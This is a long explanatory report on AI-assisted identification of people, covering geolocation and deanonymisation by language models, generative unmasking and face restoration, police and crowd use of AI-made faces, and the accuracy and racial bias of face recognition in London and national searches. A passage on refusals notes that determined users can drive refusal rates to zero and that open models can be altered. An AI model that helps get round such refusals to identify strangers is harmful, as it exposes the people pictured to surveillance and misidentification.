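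The benchmark gives the model an organised set of evidence that a real investigator would first have to collect. Software can do some of the collecting too. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) introduces a program that goes through a social media user's posts, forms guesses about the user's home, workplace or routine, and checks them against the evidence. On 50 invented users with 1,569 pictures, it scored 25 per cent above the best rival method, and the gain was largest when the clues were spread across different posts.

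Knowing where a photograph was taken can quickly narrow the search for the person in it. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) summarises a test in which OpenAI's o3 model placed 99 per cent of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area. With web search and a zoom tool, its median error for photographs of people at private homes was 1.1 kilometres, enough to identify a neighbourhood but not an address. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), however, all the models struggled to locate pictures from South Korea from the image alone. When a caption contained explicit place information, the best models came within a kilometre more than 45 per cent of the time.

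Researchers have separately tested the last step, from a description to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a language model with web access searched for the real person behind pseudonymous posts, using a description without names or account handles that was drawn from those posts. The study used only text, but a model could write a similar description from pictures. According to the 2026 paper on image anonymisation, the best result for this kind of work came from a system that linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. It found 55 per cent of the true links, and nine in ten of the links it reported were correct.

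### What a refusal prevents

Companies that offer vision-language models as an online service usually train them to decline some requests about people in pictures, such as naming a stranger. Developers do this by rewarding the model for declining, and they can also add standing instructions or a separate filter that checks requests and answers. A model trained this way may still read out a name badge or describe a uniform, since these are ordinary uses.

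Sun and colleagues distinguished what models could do from what they declined to do. The table gives their results on the reasoning tasks as percentages.

| Model | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 | 46 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 56 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 83 | 87 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 84 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1 | 87 | 88 |

GPT-5's low overall score comes mainly from its refusals. When it answered, it linked people as accurately as any model in the table except GPT-4o. It declined about 30 per cent of the tasks when set to reason briefly and 68 per cent when set to reason at length. At the middle setting, it declined 43 per cent in English and 56 per cent in Chinese. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision also declined more often in Chinese, at 28 per cent against 8 per cent in English.

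Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models questions about people in pictures. Qwen2-VL declined 51 per cent of the time for Asian people and 35 per cent for Black people, while four of the six models declined at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. A determined user may also be able to get around refusals. The image anonymisation paper cites work on inferring private attributes in which refusal rates could fall to zero. MultiPriv's people are invented, so its figures don't show how often a model would decline to name a real stranger.

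A refusal also depends on the company keeping control of the model. When a model runs on the company's computers, the company can see requests, change the filter and close accounts. When someone downloads a model and runs a private copy, the developer can't see the requests or correct the copy later, and the owner can alter it. Some open models, such as Qwen2-VL, often decline because their developers trained them to, but the developers can't enforce this after release. The small version of Qwen3-VL that nearly matched the large one could run on a good home computer.

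Some models have no way to refuse a request to identify someone. CLIP, for example, returns numbers rather than written answers, and the person running it compares those numbers with whatever names they have supplied.

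## Can generative AI recover a face that the camera did not capture?

A camera does not record most of a man's face if he is too far away or has a scarf over his mouth. An image model can fill the gaps with plausible features and produce a sharp, complete face within seconds. The result sometimes resembles the man closely enough for a face recognition program to match him, but a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture which parts the camera recorded and which the model supplied.

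### Many faces fit one picture

Blurring and shrinking both destroy detail by averaging. Suppose a camera records only the average brightness of each block of four pixels, and one block averages 100. All four pixels might have been 100, on smooth skin, or they might have been 40, 160, 40 and 160, at the edge of a scar. For one test in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) shrank faces from 128 pixels on each side to 16, which leaves one value for every 64 pixels. A vast number of different faces would shrink to the same small picture.

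A generative model chooses among them by likelihood. For a recorded picture $y$ and a possible complete face $x$,

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ measures how well the face accounts for the picture, and $p(x)$ measures how common such a face is, according to what the model learned from its training data. If a mask hides everything below the eyes, all faces with the same eyes and brow account for the picture about equally well, so the choice of nose, mouth and jaw depends almost entirely on $p(x)$. PULSE, a tool from Duke University, searches for a realistic face that would match the supplied picture when shrunk. In 2020, users gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man.

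The model can't add evidence about who the person is. Write $P$ for the person, $B$ for the blurred picture and $R$ for the restored one, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the model works from $B$ alone, then

$$I(P;R) \le I(P;B)$$

Restoration may still help a particular face recognition program. Developers train these programs mostly on clear, front-facing photographs, so a program may not use all the information in a blurred picture. A restored version can be easier for the program to use, even though it contains no more information. Restoration can also make recognition worse if the model smooths away a distinctive feature.

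### Taking off a mask

Cooper and Farid measured how close such guesses come to the real face. They took photographs of 400 people, cut away everything below the bridge of the nose, and asked commercial image tools to reconstruct the whole face. ChatGPT and Gemini reconstructed all 400. The researchers used Grok's website for only 80 of the faces because Grok had no programming interface for editing pictures.

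The researchers used ArcFace, a face recognition model, to score how closely each reconstruction matched the original photograph. Two pictures of the same person average 0.71 on this measure, and pictures of two different people average 0.04. ChatGPT's reconstructions averaged 0.34, Grok's 0.51 and Gemini's 0.52. These averages may overstate how well the tools recover a face, because each reconstruction shared the original's pose, lighting and upper half. But removing the lower half of a face also hides more than a mask does, since a mask can show the outline of the nose and jaw.

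In a second test, the researchers collected news photographs of 91 US senators wearing real medical masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The averages were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini.

Whether such a score counts as a match depends on the threshold. Cooper and Farid set theirs by fitting a bell curve to the scores of different people, which had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A false match rate of 1 per cent lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of one in a million lies 4.75 above it:

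$$0.04 + 2.33 \times 0.08 = 0.23 \qquad 0.04 + 4.75 \times 0.08 = 0.42$$

The average reconstruction scored below the stricter threshold, so the reconstructions of about half of the senators fail it. The table shows the share of reconstructions that ArcFace and a newer program, AdaFace, failed to match to the right senator.

| False match rate | Missed by ArcFace | Missed by AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
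| 1% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.01% | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.001% | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 0.0001% | 52.3% | 44.5% |

For ordinary pairs of photographs of one person, the miss rate stayed below 0.005 per cent throughout. The researchers had only 100 such pairs, so rates that small must come from fitted curves, and the table's figures for the strictest settings are extrapolations.

The same request also gives a different face each time. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the similarity scores ran from 0.29 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.42. At the one-in-a-million threshold, roughly half of those attempts would have matched him. Gemini's 100 attempts scored from 0.21 to 0.36, and none would have matched him. An investigator who kept generating faces until a search returned somebody would be choosing among guesses about what the person looks like.

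The table counts how often a reconstruction failed to match the right person, not how often one would match a wrong person. Wrong matches are the greater danger in a large gallery, where even ordinary photographs bring up strangers. They could be more frequent with reconstructed faces, since a model that favours common features may produce faces that resemble many people, but the study did not measure this. The senators are also famous, and the models may have been trained on photographs of them.

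The study also lacks a comparison with the masked photograph itself. The real eyes and brow may account for much of a reconstruction's score, and some face recognition programs can use them without inventing the rest. In July 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, published a test of 89 pre-pandemic programs on photographs with digitally drawn masks. At one false match in 100,000, the best program missed about 5 per cent of true matches, and many otherwise good ones missed 20 to 50 per cent. At the same false match rate, ArcFace missed 40.7 per cent of the senators whose masks AI had removed. The comparison is rough, because NIST started from good photographs, but it gives no reason to think that removing the mask first would help. Cooper and Farid point out that mask-aware programs need the person to be in a known database, and that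 people turn to AI unmasking when they have no idea who the person is.

### Sharpening and turning a face

Researchers disagree more about pictures in which the whole face is visible but blurred, small or turned away. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built more than 250,000 line-ups from web photographs, mostly of celebrities. Each contained one other picture of the person sought and the five pictures that the software rated most similar. The program ArcFace ranked the right picture first in 89.5 per cent of line-ups, and the older FaceNet did so in 73.0 per cent.

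The researchers then ran the line-up pictures through CFR-GAN, which turns a face to the front and removes obstructions, and CodeFormer, which sharpens it. Accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent for ArcFace and 68.7 per cent for FaceNet. NextFace, which builds a three-dimensional model of the head, cut ArcFace's accuracy to 43.4 per cent. The altered pictures often looked better to a person but matched less accurately. The researchers altered the line-up and left the search picture alone, whereas an investigator would usually alter the search picture and leave the line-up alone, so the loss of accuracy may differ in police work.

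Restoration also rescued some failures. ArcFace had got 30,535 line-ups wrong, and after restoration it got 31.9 per cent of those right. Norman and Farid therefore trained a classifier to predict which line-ups would fail, from features such as sharpness, lighting and head angle. They report that restoring only those raised ArcFace's accuracy to 92.8 per cent. That figure is probably a ceiling, since it is what a system would reach if it knew exactly which line-ups had failed:

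$$0.895 + 0.105 \times 0.319 = 0.928$$

The classifier's own results were much more modest. It correctly flagged 3,178 failing line-ups, and restoration corrected 221 of them. It also wrongly flagged 292 good line-ups, and restoration spoiled 31 of those. The net gain was 190 line-ups in a test set of 48,965, or about 0.4 percentage points.

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) reported a far larger gain in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*. Dubai Police funded the study, and three of its staff co-wrote it. The researchers damaged photographs of 3,000 people from the LFW collection in seven ways, including blur, noise and heavy compression, then restored them with a diffusion model prompted to preserve the person's identity. ArcFace's accuracy rose from 29.1 to 84.5 per cent.

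The 84.5 per cent average includes the undamaged originals, which scored 100 per cent both before and after restoration. Without them, the seven kinds of damage average about 21 per cent before restoration and 82 after. A bigger doubt is that the 84.5 per cent may rest on far fewer faces than the paper's 24,000 attempts. It is the average of the figures for each type of damage, and every one of those is a multiple of one twenty-first, such as 4.8, 9.5 and 33.3. That pattern is certain in a test on 21 people and very unlikely in a test on 3,000.

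Tests on real footage give smaller gains. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (Das, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 130 people filmed by an indoor security camera. Software correctly identified 62.6 per cent of the untouched faces. Of four ready-made restoration models, two raised this slightly, to 64.8 per cent at best, and two lowered it, to 57.7 per cent at worst.

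The researchers then tuned the models on clear photographs that they had blurred, and the best model reached 70.1 per cent. Tuning on the real footage mostly failed, and one model fell to 3.2 per cent. Real footage comes without a clear picture of the same moment to show the model what it should have produced. Das and colleagues say they trained and tested on different people, but their training pictures fill 223 folders and the whole collection has 223 people, so some of the gain may come from testing on people the models had already seen.

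One approach gets around the information limit by combining several poor pictures of the same person, such as successive video frames. The FASR++ method of dos Santos and colleagues merges the face templates from these pictures and uses the result to guide the restoration of one of them. In a test with 500 celebrities and pictures shrunk to 16 pixels, it raised the share of searches whose top match was correct from 11.8 to 59.6 per cent. With 90 people from a surveillance collection, also using shrunken pictures, the share rose from 31.1 to 52.2 per cent. GFPGAN, a ready-made restorer given a single picture, raised the share to 19.8 per cent for the celebrities but lowered it to 17.8 per cent for the surveillance collection.

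| Study | Pictures | People to choose from | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and Farid | Web photographs, mostly good | Six pictures | 89.5% | 77.8% if all restored |
| Ugail and colleagues | Web photographs, damaged on purpose | None described | 29.1% | 84.5% |
| Das and colleagues | Real camera footage | 130 | 62.6% | 57.7–64.8% ready-made, 70.1% tuned |
| dos Santos and colleagues | Surveillance collection, shrunk | 90 | 31.1% | 17.8–52.2% |

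Much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the pictures before restoration. ArcFace already got nine in ten of Norman and Farid's line-ups right, so restoration had little room to improve accuracy and a lot of room to reduce it. Ugail and colleagues began with pictures that the software could hardly use. The type of damage also matters, because a researcher who blurs a clear photograph applies a known process that a model can learn to reverse, while real camera images combine poor focus, movement, compression and bad light in unknown proportions. Testing on celebrities also makes restoration look better than it would be for strangers, because a model may have learned the celebrities' real features.

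All of these galleries are much smaller than a police database, and the ones with a stated size always included the right person. The tests therefore don't show how often restoring a poor picture of someone who isn't in the gallery produces a convincing match with someone else. An investigator is probably better off searching with several untouched frames than with one restored frame. The worse the original picture was, the less trust the restored one deserves.

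### Cameras that restore faces by themselves

Some surveillance cameras enhance the faces they capture, so an investigator may have no unaltered image to check. For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 faces from three widely used camera models, one made by Huawei and two by Hikvision. In automatic mode, these cameras photograph people as they pass and save only the face. When they detect poor conditions, they also turn on face enhancement, which the researchers warn can create unnatural or invented features, particularly when it uses deep learning.

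In the study, 100 people rated the pictures, with a separate score for fidelity, meaning whether the face seemed real and free of invented detail. The raters had no clear photograph of each person for comparison, so a face that looked natural but belonged to nobody could have scored well. The study did not measure how far enhancement changed anyone's apparent identity, and a detective looking at the saved picture would have no better way to tell.

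### Sketches and pasted features

Long before image generators existed, police ran face recognition searches with faces that no camera had recorded. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school reported in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) that at least half a dozen American police departments allowed searches with sketches drawn from a witness's memory. In one experiment she cites, using a gallery of 10,000 photographs, the right person appeared among the top 200 candidates in only about one sketch search in twenty.

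The New York Police Department also edited photographs before searching. Its staff pasted in open eyes or a closed mouth from other people's pictures, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. In 2017 its face recognition system returned nothing useful for a blurred picture of a man stealing beer. A detective thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photograph of Harrelson. Detectives picked a man from the results, and officers later arrested him.

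Generative restoration does the same kind of thing as pasting a stranger's mouth onto a photograph, but faster and with better-looking results. Unlike someone editing by hand, who knows which part is false, a user who asks a model for a clearer picture may not realise that it has replaced anything.

### Suspects drawn by ChatGPT

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, use AI-generated images of suspects instead of pencil sketches. Officer Mike Bonasera interviews the witness, draws a basic sketch and uses ChatGPT to turn it into an image that looks like a photograph. The witness asks for changes until the face seems right. Bonasera made the first image for an attempted kidnapping in April 2025 and another for a shooting that November, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. The November image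 carried a notice that it was based on witness statements and did not show a real person.

Bonasera argues that the public ignores pencil drawings and that the April picture brought a surge of tips. He had also tested the method on old sketches and thought the results closely resembled the suspects police later identified. Neither claim is strong evidence. A surge of tips shows that a picture got attention, but most of the tips could be wrong. In the test on old sketches, he already knew what the suspects looked like. Neither case had led to an arrest when PetaPixel reported on them.

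Viewers can see that a pencil drawing is approximate. A photo-like version shows skin texture and the exact shape of a nostril, most of which the witness never described, and viewers can't tell those details from the remembered ones. Any real information still comes from the interview, and Bonasera says that forensic artists are still needed for it. Police could also use the picture in a face search. McFarland, in *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI*, lists facial recognition among the ideas the department was working on. The results with hand-drawn sketches suggest that such a search would mostly fail, and the picture's realism would make a wrong candidate look more convincing.

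In July 2026 the coroner of Sacramento County, California, published an AI-generated picture of a dead man to learn his name (CBS News, *Sacramento County coroner uses AI-generated image to help identify unhoused man*, 2026). A poor likeness could delay the identification or upset the wrong family, but it would not make anyone a suspect. That September the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, stopped using AI to enhance pictures of suspects. His office had taken down an altered image that it posted after a break-in at a speedway (Weston, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, 2026).

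### Faces made by the crowd

The best-known cases began with members of the public. On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X then used Grok to remove his mask in frames from a bystander's video. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions that circulated, including one in which the agent was smiling.

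The name Steve Grove soon spread with the pictures, and at least two men with that name received angry messages. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed the shop owner's personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. News organisations later identified the agent as a different man.

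It is unclear where the name attached to the picture came from, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. Cooper and Farid blame the unmasked image for the misidentification, and Tuquero notes that the shop owner did look like it. No report mentions a face recognition search. People may have noticed the resemblance, or somebody may have supplied the name first and the picture made it believable. The publisher probably became a target only because he had the same name.

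After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, the FBI released grainy pictures of a person of interest. A user of X posted what looked like a high-resolution video of him, but its maker admitted that generative AI had added false details, according to Lead Stories (2025). A sheriff's office in Utah also posted an AI-made picture on Facebook, describing it as a "much clearer image of the suspect", according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

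When police arrested a suspect and published his photograph, some people compared it with the AI versions and decided he was the wrong man. AAP's *Charlie Kirk shooting sparks wave of online falsehoods* traced one such claim to edited pictures, and Gizmodo found the same comparison in a TikTok video. Gizmodo also notes that after Will Smith slapped Chris Rock at the 2022 Academy Awards, people enlarged screenshots with AI, and that an odd patch the software left on Rock's cheek persuaded some viewers he had worn padding.

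### The defence that a picture is only a lead

Police who search with altered faces, or publish them, say that the result is only a lead. New York's police responded this way to Garvie's findings, and the Home Office says something similar about retrospective matches in Britain. The argument is reasonable for a public appeal, because a caller who recognises a face usually knows something else about the person, such as where he works, and officers can check that without relying on the picture.

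An identification is weaker when the same picture is used both to find a name and to confirm it, as the restored portrait was in the invented shop theft. Checking the original frame may not help, because it was often too poor to compare, which is why someone restored it. Norman and Farid recommend recording which restoration tools an agency used, with what settings and when, so that courts and auditors know that software has altered a picture. An agency whose cameras enhance faces automatically might not be able to supply that record.

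A bad picture can do more harm than wasting time on wrong names, even if it is called a lead. Wrong names have led to arrests. Someone who knows the real suspect may also see a jaw that the model invented, decide that the picture shows somebody else, and not call, and police would have no way of knowing.

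## How accurate is face recognition in real use?

Developers submit their face recognition programs to NIST, which tests them on the same photographs, including police mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings. In its one-to-many test, NIST counts how often a search misses someone who is in the gallery. It also counts how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns another person with a similarity score above the threshold. NIST calculates both error rates per search, but the false match rate per comparison between two images.

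With good pictures, the best programs rarely miss anyone. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for one of the leaders, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. NIST adds results as developers submit new versions, and the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest round. These rankings compare programs on NIST's photographs, so a police force still has to find out how often a program fails on frames from a shop camera.

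According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the remaining errors came largely from ageing, injury and poor pictures. A police search can easily involve two of these problems, since the arrest photograph may be ten years old and the frame from the scene may be blurred.

Error rates also differ between groups. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites evidence, including a 2019 NIST study, that false positives are more common for Black people, women and some age groups. London's Metropolitan Police knew from NIST's results that its own algorithm performed well, but still had Britain's National Physical Laboratory test it for police use, partly to look for differences by race, age and sex.

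### Blurred, dark and turned faces

Cuellar and colleagues wanted face recognition error rates for pictures like those American police publish in appeals, which are often dark, blurred and taken from the side. They used the image generator StyleGAN3 to produce 50,000 faces of people who don't exist, so that they could damage the pictures by known amounts. A second program labelled each face by sex and race.

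In each trial they put 167 of these faces in a gallery and ran 167 searches, 83 for faces in the gallery and 84 for faces outside it. They repeated this 256 times. They changed the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution of the search pictures, one at a time and in steps. They used ArcFace to compare the faces, at the threshold its developers recommend.

Missed matches rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly peaked near the original quality and fell as the damage increased, although low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many. The researchers say false positives fell because damage lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of true matches. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

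False positives, in which the system matches a face to the wrong person, tended to be most common for Black people, especially Black women, and were often least common for white men. This gap shrank as image quality fell, but the gap in missed matches widened, with Asian and Black women missed more often.

Cuellar and colleagues worry that false positives are most common when a picture looks ideal, which is when investigators are least likely to doubt the result. Restoring a poor picture might add to the problem, because it brings the picture closer to the quality at which photos of different people get the highest similarity scores.

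The trends in this experiment are more reliable than the rates. Its gallery of 167 faces is about 100,000 times smaller than the gallery British police search. Each search picture was also an altered copy of the generated face in the gallery, so the test didn't include differences in age, expression or camera. The researchers used the generator again to turn the heads, which slightly changed even the faces it hadn't turned, so they had to shift the curve for turned heads to compensate.

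They also conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They put its false positive rate at 0.0001 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison and 1.01 per cent for firearms. But the face recognition figure comes from one-to-one checks of good photographs, while a police search involves millions of comparisons.

### Training on faces of people who don't exist

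Developers also use generated faces to train recognition programs. Training requires several pictures each of a great many people, and developers have usually taken these from the web without permission. A generator can make pictures of invented people instead, but it has to vary the light and angle while keeping each person's identity the same. If a person's face changes so much between pictures that it looks like someone else's, the recognition program learns to treat two people as one.

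In principle, a developer can generate equal numbers of faces from every group, which is hard to do with photographs from the web. But a generator doesn't produce that balance by itself. Cuellar and colleagues used StyleGAN3, which was trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Of the 44,438 generated faces they kept, 73 per cent were white and 5 per cent Black, so they had to sample selectively to match the American population.

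Generating more Black faces for training would even up the numbers but might not add enough variety. The researchers used a common setting that makes faces more alike by pulling each one towards the generator's average, and they caution that such data may show too narrow a range of faces. A recognition program learns to tell Black women apart by training on pictures of Black women who differ from one another, so if the generated faces are too similar, equal numbers may do little to reduce false matches. NIST tests finished programs, so its results do not show whether generated training pictures caused a better score for one group.

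### When almost nobody is wanted

Live face recognition has the same difficulty as automatic alerts for fights, because nearly everyone who walks past the camera is of no interest to the police. Suppose 50,000 people pass in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 per cent of those on the list and gives one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. Then

$$\text{true alerts} = 10 \times 0.9 = 9 \qquad \text{false alerts} = \frac{49{,}990}{10{,}000} \approx 5$$

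and about 64 per cent of the alerts are correct. If only one wanted person passes that day, the expected number of true alerts drops to 0.9 while the false alerts stay at 5. Now about 15 per cent of alerts are correct. The software is the same on both days, so an officer who hears only its error rates can't tell how far to trust an alert.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports detection and false alert rates for one product. It used recordings from 2022, when 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them ten times, among crowds of passers-by. The laboratory ran the recordings through the Corsight software with a watchlist of 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, which some forces have used, the software detected volunteers on 89 per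 cent of their walks when their photographs were on the watchlist. When their photographs were not on it, the software gave seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks.

Police watchlists are smaller, and false alerts fall roughly in proportion to the length of the list. The laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 faces with a list of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800. In the example above, the longer list would give about nine true and nine false alerts. Removing nine-tenths of its names at random would not improve the ratio, because the number of listed people passing the camera would probably also fall to a tenth. A shorter list improves the ratio when police keep the people likely to pass that camera.

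The 89 per cent detection rate is probably higher than it would be in real use. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the recordings, and the organisers had asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Even so, detection ranged from 84 to 93 per cent depending on the day of filming.

All seven false alerts came from three people, and the group averages imply that one Black woman triggered five of them. An average of one in 5,700 can therefore mean that most people never trigger an alert while a few trigger them repeatedly. Someone who resembles a person on the list and walks past the camera on the way to work would be one of those few.

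Seven alerts are too few to show whether the software treats groups differently. The laboratory rates it as equitable at that threshold because the differences were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference between groups was statistically significant. With that setting and a list of 18,000, the expected false alert rate was one in 1,900 overall and about one in 375 for Black women. The College of Policing suggests a rate below one in 1,000 in most situations, which the overall rate meets but the rate for Black women far exceeds.

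### What the cameras in London recorded

The Metropolitan Police has used live face recognition operationally since 2020. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when deployments led to 962 arrests. More than a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In the same period the force scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 per cent, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

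Two smaller trials offer a comparison. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras for six months instead of working from a van. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports the number of arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the numbers of faces scanned and false alerts. The railway police ran the other trial at London stations, at a cost of £320,000 (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

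| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | over 170 | 1 |
| Railway police at London stations, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 |

The trials in Croydon and at London stations scanned about the same number of faces, and each produced one false alert. Nearly every alert in Croydon was correct. At the stations, the false alert was the only one after 330,000 faces, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The trials differed in how many people on the watchlist passed the cameras and were detected, which the false-alert rate doesn't show.

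Both sides quote the Metropolitan Police's figures accurately but use different denominators. The force divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives about one false alert per 300,000 faces, far better than the College of Policing's guideline. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the technology highly accurate and cited more than 2,100 arrests in total and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

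Critics compare the number of arrests with the number of faces scanned. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about three arrests for every 10,000 faces. It also reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent. The 2020 figure may rest on very few alerts, since seven false alerts out of eight would produce it. If the 0.56 per cent refers to Rowley's 12 false alerts, there were a little over 2,100 alerts in 2025, about twice the number of arrests.

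The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. These alerts were mostly correct, because the system had found the person on the list. Police also put people on watchlists for other reasons, as with the missing girl in South Wales. The error rate has no bearing on whether such people belong on a list, which is a policy question.

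The harder dispute is over the ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how many of the passers-by were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times, which most statisticians would not call significant. If a quarter were, this would happen about once in 2,400 times.

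The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) introduces a study by Garbett, a Green Party member of the assembly, who found that more than half of the deployments were in areas with a larger share of Black residents than London as a whole. This makes an innocent explanation of the eight in ten more plausible, but it also means that Black Londoners pass the cameras more often than others. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since a Black passer-by is most likely to resemble a Black person on the list. Ten alerts are too few to separate these causes from a fault in the software.

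The published totals don't include people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, because nobody counts them. Only a test with known volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, can measure how often the cameras miss someone.

### Ten million comparisons

In a retrospective search, the size of the gallery works against the police. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 10 million pictures brings up 10 strangers on average. For a false match rate $m$ and a gallery of $N$ pictures, the chance of at least one stranger is

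$$1 - (1-m)^N \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995$$

To bring that chance down to one search in a hundred, the false match rate would have to be one in a billion.

### The bias in Britain's national search

The face search in the Police National Database uses software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the version that British forces were using. The laboratory took photographs of the same 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 London custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

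These were sharp photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so that near-perfect score is an upper limit for police work rather than a typical result. The laboratory repeated the searches after removing each volunteer's own picture from the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was a stranger. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the gallery, and the share that returned a stranger when the person was not.

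| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about one search for a white volunteer in the whole test returned someone else, compared with nearly one in ten searches for Black women. Race alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the false match rate was 0.4 per cent for Black men and 5.3 per cent for Asian men, and people under 42 did much worse than older people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the system missed some groups more often than others. It found the right person in 98 per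 cent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91 per cent for white volunteers and 87 per cent for Black volunteers.

A false match puts a stranger in the gallery at risk of becoming a suspect. That stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so the risk to each group depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results to match arrests in England and Wales, where Black women account for about 1 per cent of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were still 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates.

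The police database differs from the test gallery in two ways, with opposite effects. Black women made up a sixth of the test gallery, which is likely far more than their share of the police database, so the test exaggerates how often they would come up relative to white men. But the police database is also about a hundred times larger. If 1 per cent of its 19 million custody pictures show Black women, that is 190,000 pictures, six times as many as in the test. If the mix of people were the same as in the test, the 2.7 per cent of searches that returned a stranger at 0.80 would become an average of nearly three strangers per search. The test returned no strangers at 0.90, but a search of a database a hundred times larger might.

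The Home Office reports in its *Summary* (2025) that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the gallery. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99 per cent, and these are also the settings with large gaps between groups. "Limited" therefore understates a difference that appears at the ordinary setting.

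Police had an operational reason to prefer a looser setting, because any stricter one returns fewer matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. An investigator may see an empty list as a lost lead, even when it is the correct result.

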